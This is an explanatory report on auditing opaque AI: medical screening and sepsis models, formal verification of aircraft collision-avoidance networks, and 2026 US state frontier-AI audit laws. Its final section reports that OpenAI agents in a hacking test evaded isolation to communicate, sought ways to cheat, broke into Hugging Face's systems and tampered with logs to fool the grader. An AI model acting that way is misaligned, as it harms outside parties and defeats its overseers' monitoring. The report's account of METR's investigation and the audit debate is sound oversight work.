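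Updates cause similar trouble, because they can change which women get a second reader even when the average stays the same. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Of 200 interval cancers, version 1.7 gave the top score to 90 and version 2.1 to 89, but 23 cancers had moved up to the top score and 24 had dropped out of it.

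### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model to warn hospitals which patients would develop sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. University of Michigan researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

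According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's sepsis model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model had partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected.

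The failure is a stronger argument for outside testing than for readable models. The first version was a logistic regression, the same simple type of formula as the one with 42 retinal measurements. It was opaque because Epic kept it proprietary. If hospitals had been able to read it, they might have noticed that it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and objected that doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. But the formula would not have revealed the problem with the billing codes. To find that, hospitals would have needed records of how Epic had prepared its data.

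Epic replaced the model in 2022 with boosted trees, which are much harder to read. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, so a rule that allowed only readable models would have kept the worse version in use.

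The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital would have needed an alert threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37, and between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those thresholds did not have sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the outside studies of that version and found an AUC of 0.65. Two other Epic models also fell short of the company's figures.

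### Race in X-rays

Outcome tests can also miss what a network has learned. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. Features that doctors could name predicted race much less well. Breast density and age together gave an AUC of only 0.61, and body-mass index gave 0.55 for chest X-rays. The networks still did well after filtering had removed all recognisable anatomy from the image, and a ninth of the image was usually enough.

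These networks were trained to predict race. A network trained to find disease might also learn to detect race and use it as a shortcut, which could make it miss more disease in Black patients, for instance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested thousands of chest X-ray models for this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They froze each model's learned representation and trained a new final layer to predict race, sex or age from it. Models that carried more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. Retraining could close the gaps at the original hospital, but often not at others.

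A model may also carry information that it does not use. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that networks trained to detect a single disease held about as much racial information as a network trained on ordinary photographs. Racial gaps in missed disease also tended to disappear after they adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases. In their own experiment, Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to the lungs. On data from another hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738.

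Newer and more general models may be worse. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model trained on both images and text missed disease at different rates across demographic groups, with larger gaps than radiologists had.

The evidence is more limited for breast screening. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether all groups benefited equally. Kelly and colleagues found no notable disparities between ethnic groups when they compared Google's program with human readers, but some groups had very few cancers.

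An auditor can investigate all this even if the model isn't readable. She needs patients' demographic data to compare error rates, and white-box access to repeat Yang and colleagues' test. That test shows that a representation contains information about race, but not how the representation encodes it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to defend opaque models. He argues that medicine often lacks a reliable account of why a treatment works, and that plausible accounts have led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. He would therefore ask for careful evidence of accuracy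 and benefit before an explanation.

The comparison with drugs is weakest where software changes. Lithium tablets contain the same substance in every hospital and every year, but screening software can give different scores after an update or on a new scanner. A trial of one version is therefore only indirect evidence about the next.

Trials also take years. MASAI's final result came out almost five years after the first participant enrolled, and by then version 2.1 of Transpara had been available to clinics for over a year. The NHS has just started recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, as The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Few developers could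 pay for a trial of that size with every release.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned against relying on post-hoc explanations to fill this gap. If a heat map highlights the part of a lung where a doctor can see pneumonia, she may conclude that the network recognised the pneumonia, even if it was responding to something else in the same area. Like the retina network's heat maps, this one doesn't show what the network found there, so she relies on her own expectations to interpret it. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend thorough testing instead. Boris Babic and colleagues, whose argument HealthExec summarises in *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, point out that the opaque model still makes the decision, whatever explanation accompanies it.

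*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that this goes too far, because even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together. MASAI gave radiologists the scores and the circles together, so nobody knows how much the circles contributed. A trial could test the paper's claim by giving half the radiologists only the scores.

The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a slightly less accurate model might do more good if doctors understand it, because a model's benefit depends on what doctors and patients do with its output. This is possible, but radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with a network they could not understand than without it.

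### What device regulators require

Neither US nor EU regulators require medical models to use calculations that a person can follow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Developers often show this by testing the device on stored cases, and they rarely need a randomised trial. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates, so a developer that tests each update as the plan requires does not have to apply again.

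EU law requires a clinical evaluation of software that helps doctors diagnose disease, and a notified body must assess most such software. The developer of an ordinary image-reading program can generally base the evaluation on existing studies and accuracy tests. The AI Act's further duties for such products do not yet apply.

Few cleared devices have evidence comparable to MASAI. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, and only 12 of those studies were randomised. Some devices may have trials that the summaries omit or that were completed after clearance. Even so, the argument that trials can replace understanding currently applies to only a small fraction of cleared devices.

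### What a readability rule would remove

Radiology accounted for 692 of those 903 devices. Modern image-reading software relies heavily on neural networks, so a rule that allowed only human-readable models would probably exclude most of the listed devices. Rudin's case for simple models depends on data in tables with meaningful columns, so it offers little help with images.

MASAI's results allow a rough estimate of what breast screening would lose if it had to give up AI. In a programme that screens a million women and gets the same results as in Sweden, radiologists would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening (roughly 450 to 2,500, based on the trial's confidence interval) and do about 920,000 more readings. Most of MASAI's radiologists read over 5,000 examinations a year. At 5,000 each, the extra work would occupy 184 radiologists for a year.

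The 1,400 cancers are not an estimate of deaths, because some would never have harmed anyone and radiologists would find others at the next screening, perhaps in time. The trial's central estimate implies about 210 additional interval cancers, but the number could be zero or negative. A country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, would save much less work with the AI. A readable model might recover part of the benefit, though nobody has tested one in a trial like MASAI.

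A regulator worried about untested versions could require two checks that are less burdensome than making the model readable or running a new trial. Before each update, the developer would have to run the new version on stored mammograms from women whose later health is known, and report the results by scanner, age and ethnicity. Each clinic would then run it for a few weeks without using its results. Larsen and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues have shown that both steps are feasible, but they relied on images that the Norwegian and British screening services had kept and linked to later diagnoses. A service without such records would have to collect them first, which takes at least two years for interval cancers.

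## Aircraft collision avoidance: certification rules that neural networks do not fit

Regulators have cleared hundreds of medical AI devices without requiring that anyone be able to follow their calculations. Aviation authorities, by contrast, approve software by a method that a trained neural network can hardly satisfy, although nobody wrote it with neural networks in mind. This has largely kept neural networks out of systems where an error could bring down an aircraft. Engineers who wanted to use them in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, needed another kind of evidence. Their search for it helped produce software that can prove facts about a network even when nobody can follow its calculations.

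### Tracing every line of code

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada approve commercial airborne software mainly through a standard called DO-178C, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). The standard has five levels, from A for the most critical software to E for the least. A developer may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it is just as safe.

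*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that DO-178C requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, so that each line has a purpose. At the more critical levels, tests must also exercise the structure of the code.

Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when another aircraft is within 1,500 feet and getting closer. A programmer writes one line: `if distance < 1500 and closing, then warn`. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough: an aircraft at 1,000 feet that is closing (warning), one at 1,000 feet that is moving away (no warning), and one at 2,000 feet that is closing (no warning). If a line of the program never runs during the tests for all the requirements, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

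The code that runs a neural network is short and mostly repeats the same steps of multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero. Every line can be traced to the requirement to run the network, and a few tests would exercise them all. But the same code, with the same test coverage, could run a network that steered aircraft into each other. The safe and unsafe networks would differ in their weights, and the choice of 0.31 over 0.29 for a particular weight can't be traced to a requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this as a gap in the current certification process.

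### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. It uses seven inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose safe vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. For horizontal manoeuvres, it chooses between "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

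The designers scored each piece of advice in advance for each of millions of situations and stored the scores in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the difficulty of storing this table on an aircraft.

| Version | Storage |
|---|---|
| Table as first calculated | Hundreds of gigabytes |
| Table with fewer situations | Over 2 GB |
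| Roughly what older avionics could hold | 120 MB |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB |

Modern hardware can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues also tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 MB gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of situations, compared with about 2% for the network.

The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, so the team replaced it with 45 small networks, each for one combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. The new system was slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.45 per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. They reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

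Although nobody wrote the table's 600 million scores by hand either, each comes from a stated calculation for one specified situation, and engineers can go through the entries one by one. A network also gives answers for all the situations between those in the table, so any finite set of tests leaves gaps.

### How a solver proves a property

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to close those gaps with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. One of their properties was that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The lowest score marks the best advice, so for every input with

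1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet
−0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 radians
relative heading ≥ 3.10 radians
own speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second

the network must satisfy

score(clear) > min[score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)]

The solver looks for an input in this range that breaks the inequality. If it finds one, the engineers have a counterexample they can run through the network. If it shows that none can exist, the property holds for every input in the range.

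A tiny invented network shows how a solver can cover infinitely many inputs. The network takes an input x between −1 and 1, has two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs a + b. An engineer wants proof that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately proves only that the output is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. When x is zero or more, b is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. When x is negative, a is zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. These cases include every input, so the output never exceeds 1.5. If the limit were 0.8, the solver could return x = 0.9 as a counterexample.

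Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units. Splitting on every unit could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, first narrows the range of values each unit can take, and splits only when that fails to settle the unit. For the head-on property, it needed about 52,000 splits across 42 networks.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
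| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays under a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
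| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation, after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Intruder nearby, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
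| Distant intruder, in a narrower range: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to the "weak left" property exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table in that situation, and the team planned to retrain the network. The other 35 showed that a property was badly chosen. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable. Reluplex rounds its numbers as it calculates, so Katz and colleagues did not claim an absolute guarantee.

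### True proofs that cover little

The head-on property offers little reassurance, because at those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting and a turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly help. The proof rules out an absurd piece of advice, but Katz and colleagues left for later the question of whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time when the tables' advice was "clear", but only 57% to 70% of the time when the tables called for a turn. Part of this disagreement may come from changes to the tables, since the study's tables cover about 450 million situations and the earlier one covered 120 million. Even so, an engineer could know that all the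 proofs Katz and colleagues listed were correct and still not know that the networks differed this much from the system they were meant to replace.

Boniol and colleagues also shrank the tables without a network, using a binary decision diagram, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and merges identical branches. Their diagram gives exactly the same advice as the tables and takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each previous piece of advice, or about 12 MB in all. Its 1.5 million lines of automatically generated code are impractical to read, but the team checked them against every entry in the tables.

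The diagrams also make it easy to check properties of the tables themselves. The tables satisfy the "weak left" property that the network broke. But they violate the "strong right" property when the previous advice was a right turn, a case that Katz and colleagues had not checked. So either the tables or the property is wrong in that case.

The certification rule may therefore have been less of a burden than it seemed in 2018, when a network looked like the only version small enough. However, unlike the networks, the diagrams store only the best advice and not the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several aircraft at once.

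### What solvers can check in 2026

Solvers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that still uses the ACAS Xu networks and now allows 116 seconds for each check. Across all the networks in the main track, the winning solver settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

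Complete proofs now reach networks with a few million weights. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) obtained one for an image classifier from the competition's collection. The largest network of that type in the collection has 3.8 million weights, nearly 300 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the property they proved was much narrower, typically that the classifier will keep its answer for one particular picture if every pixel changes very slightly. The competition also includes a network with 138 million weights, but its inclusion does not mean that anyone can prove much about it, and some of the problems set for it let only a single pixel change.

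Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained in this way to sort small photographs into ten categories. Those trained to withstand tiny changes in brightness were right about 84% of the time, and those trained to withstand changes four times as large, 57% of the time. Ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same photographs. Requiring provable behaviour can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, at least for images and with current training methods.

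An aviation authority would also need to trust the solver. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to produce a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so only once. The runner-up had no such errors, but it was largely the work of Anthropic's Claude, another system whose internals nobody can fully read. The organisers want every solver to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the solver or its author.

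### Where the aviation rules stand

EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. Their committee began work in 2019 and first published an analysis of why existing standards could not be relied on for AI. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, slides from SAE International (2025) for an FAA meeting gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

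EASA published its own proposal on 10 November 2025, as the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records. It responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that is built with supervised or unsupervised learning and that assists people or works in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, a conference paper by EASA (2026) still presented the first as a proposal. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, but it does not give manufacturers a way to get a network certified.

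A network that advised a remote pilot about collisions might eventually qualify under the European proposal, but one that turned the aircraft without a person involved apparently would not. The proposal also leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for later. Until the new rules are final, manufacturers have no settled route for putting a neural network in charge of a critical function.

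Regulators will probably ask for a different kind of traceability. After studying a network that detects runways, EASA and the company Daedalean recommended tracing the training data to its origins and checking that it covers the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. They also called for repeatable training and evidence about the finished network's performance and guarantees.

### Why the method does not reach language models

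ACAS Xu suits formal verification unusually well. Each of its small networks takes only five numbers as input, each with a known minimum and maximum. Engineers can write "never advise 'clear' when an aircraft is straight ahead" as an inequality. They also have a table to compare the network with.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible text inputs that are only 20 fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access might have to try every one of them to prove a property. White-box access helps only if the inputs form a set that can be described compactly, like the ranges of distance and speed for ACAS Xu. Forcing a whole model to respond smoothly to small input changes would make proofs easier, but the paper argues that this damages the model's abilities and gives guarantees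 too weak to be worth it.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to specify what to prove. Nobody has an inequality that separates harmful medical advice from good advice, and nobody can define a cancer in terms of pixels, although a trial can count the cancers that a screening program misses.

One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows how far verification of language has progressed. Its designers took sentences that people might send to a chatbot, including requests for medical advice, and produced reworded versions of each. A language model turned every version into a list of numbers, which the designers shortened to 30. They drew a box around the numbers for each sentence and its rewordings. The task was to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights, gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof does not cover the language model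 that produced the numbers, or any rewording that falls outside the box.

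## Frontier AI: the audit laws of 2026 and an investigation at OpenAI

No solver can prove that a language model is safe, so American states that want outside checks on frontier models have turned to auditors. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois was the third state to regulate these developers, after California and New York, and the first to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

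The day after the signing, OpenAI began a round of tests in which hundreds of its AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No audit law applied to OpenAI yet, but it invited three outside researchers to investigate, and their report describes a voluntary outside check in unusual detail.

The California, New York and Illinois laws all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They differ on audits, and other state measures cover the auditors.

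| State measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents; no audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Similar duties; no audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Annual audit of the largest developers |
| California SB 813 | Law | State working groups write standards for auditors |
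| California AB 1405 | Law | Auditors must register with the state |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | State commission studies how to license auditors |
| California AB 1, the ASSURE Act | Proposed on 7 December | State would place evaluators inside the largest developers |

### Which developers Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in less than 12 days. The act requires audits only of "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still publish basic information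 about them and report serious incidents.

The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The law does not cover an employer that uses a frontier model to reject applicants unfairly, or a small model that decides who gets a loan.

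The $500 million threshold exempts start-ups from audits, which removes much of the concern that audit costs burden small firms most. Some critics think audits would waste money at firms of any size. The technology trade association CCIA argued against an audit requirement in New York because it would "create inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety", and pointed out that the EU's code of practice lets developers of general-purpose models assess themselves.

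New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation that industry strongly influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. Perhaps these two expect the audits to be affordable, or to cost their competitors more.

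From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and share the cost of administering the law. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. Outsiders will at least be able to compare the Illinois list with the handful of companies known to train very large models, whereas New York City has no list of filers for hiring software.

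### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerously capable, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company chooses what to promise on each subject.

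The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties, which largely means checking whether it kept its own promises. Suppose two companies test their models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The first company's framework forbids release if a model completes more than 20% of the test tasks, and the second's sets the limit at 60%. Both models complete 40%, and both companies release them. The auditor must report that the first company broke its framework and the second complied, although the models are equally dangerous. The first company could get a clean report next year by raising its limit.

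A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Fear of embarrassment may therefore deter companies from weakening their frameworks, but the law sets no minimum standard that a framework must meet.

The audit can therefore mislead people who take it as a judgement on safety. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check the books of large companies. An accountant who approves a company's accounts does not promise that the business is sound, and the Illinois audit is limited in the same way. Investors mostly understand this, but the public has no such experience with AI audits, and a developer could advertise a clean report as proof that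 its model is safe.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. A company that tests its models carefully but lets its sales department overrule the results might do badly on that part.

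### Access, secrecy and penalties

The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of anything the developer published with redactions. It doesn't specify whether these materials include the model itself. If an auditor wanted to repeat a weapons test, the developer could answer that its records already show whether it ran the test it promised. The auditor would have an even weaker claim to inspect the weights. The law doesn't require anyone to understand how the model reaches its answers, so it doesn't exclude any type of model.

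Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, so the law allows a developer to make the auditor read documents on its premises, stop her from copying them and restrict her note-taking. But an auditor without notes or copies would find it hard to defend her conclusions if the company later disputed them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary of the findings. The developer may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, so they may see no more of the audit than the public does unless they obtain the full report another way, such as through a lawsuit.

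A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in New York City, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

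### Missing standards and scarce auditors

Under SB 315, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". BSA, a trade association for software companies, objects to audit mandates, arguing that no agreed standards for AI audits exist. Even the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for audits, says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the voluntary one NIST published in 2023. Without an agreed standard, two competent auditors could examine the same company and reach different findings, as auditors of hiring software already do. The aviation industry's committee on machine learning has a narrower task and has spent about seven years on its standard.

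This objection is much stronger against an audit of safety itself than against the audit Illinois requires. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if experts disagree about which tests are good enough. Because the Illinois audit is narrow, it provides less information about safety, but auditors are more likely to be ready for it by 2028.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors and their standards in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the bodies that would audit AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting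 an AI audit. The governor's office calls these the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but the working groups still have to write them.

Despite that headline, the Transparency Coalition's account of the two laws mentions no requirement that developers commission an audit. For now, the registry may matter most to auditors whom developers hire to comply with Illinois law. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an auditor working there on an Illinois report might have to register in California. Registration could keep out incompetent firms. It could also delay university groups and non-profits that already do this work, depending on what the state counts as an audit.

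Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious. It directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

There may also be too few auditors. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits in California, but only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the legislative analysis by Bennett (2025), *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*. Legislators later removed the audit requirement. Illinois is giving the industry two years less than that draft did.

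Developers also compete for the same experts. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report on California's law from the Carnegie Endowment, lists 13 writers and five advisers. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of the advisers to OpenAI. The report, which Ziosi (2026) co-wrote, says that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A legal duty to hire auditors would create paid work for such experts outside the developers, which is a reason to impose the duty before there are enough of them.

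### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 follows the approach named in the Carnegie report's title. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies gain some power to verify what the companies say. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without third-party verification, California would probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed another gap.

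In a controlled test, OpenAI had been measuring how well its agents could hack into software, and it had given some of them impossible tasks by mistake. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, looked for ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how the test would score them. About 700 agents took part.

The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires a report only for a "critical safety incident". MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* lists four kinds:

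| What happens | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Far below the law's idea of a catastrophe |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguable |

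Only the last of these might fit, and a lawyer could argue either way. Illinois defines critical safety incidents in nearly the same way, and adds that the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents did tamper with the records of their own actions, during a test of hacking rather than deception. But the tampering seems to have been intended to fool the program that marked the test, and the tampering that succeeded was small in scale.

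*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's web page about her new bill, says it is unclear whether the incident met the threshold, a less definite position than the state's. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader SB 1047 and sign the narrower law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in.

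California gives a developer 15 days to report an ordinary critical incident and 24 hours if life is in imminent danger (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Illinois allows 72 hours for ordinary incidents, and the ASSURE Act would allow 24, or one hour when lives are at imminent risk. But a shorter deadline makes no difference if the incident falls outside the law's definition. Illinois copied California's conditions about death and injury, so a similar break-in in 2028 might not require a report there either. The ASSURE Act would rewrite the definition to include incidents like those of summer 2026.

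### Three researchers, six days and seven questions

OpenAI reached an agreement with the evaluation organisation METR on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms and the findings. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

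The researchers agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last of these. The researchers did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the investigation.

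An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not run basic experiments, such as giving the model a similar task with a clearer prohibition to see whether it still broke the rules. They had to work from records of what it had already done.

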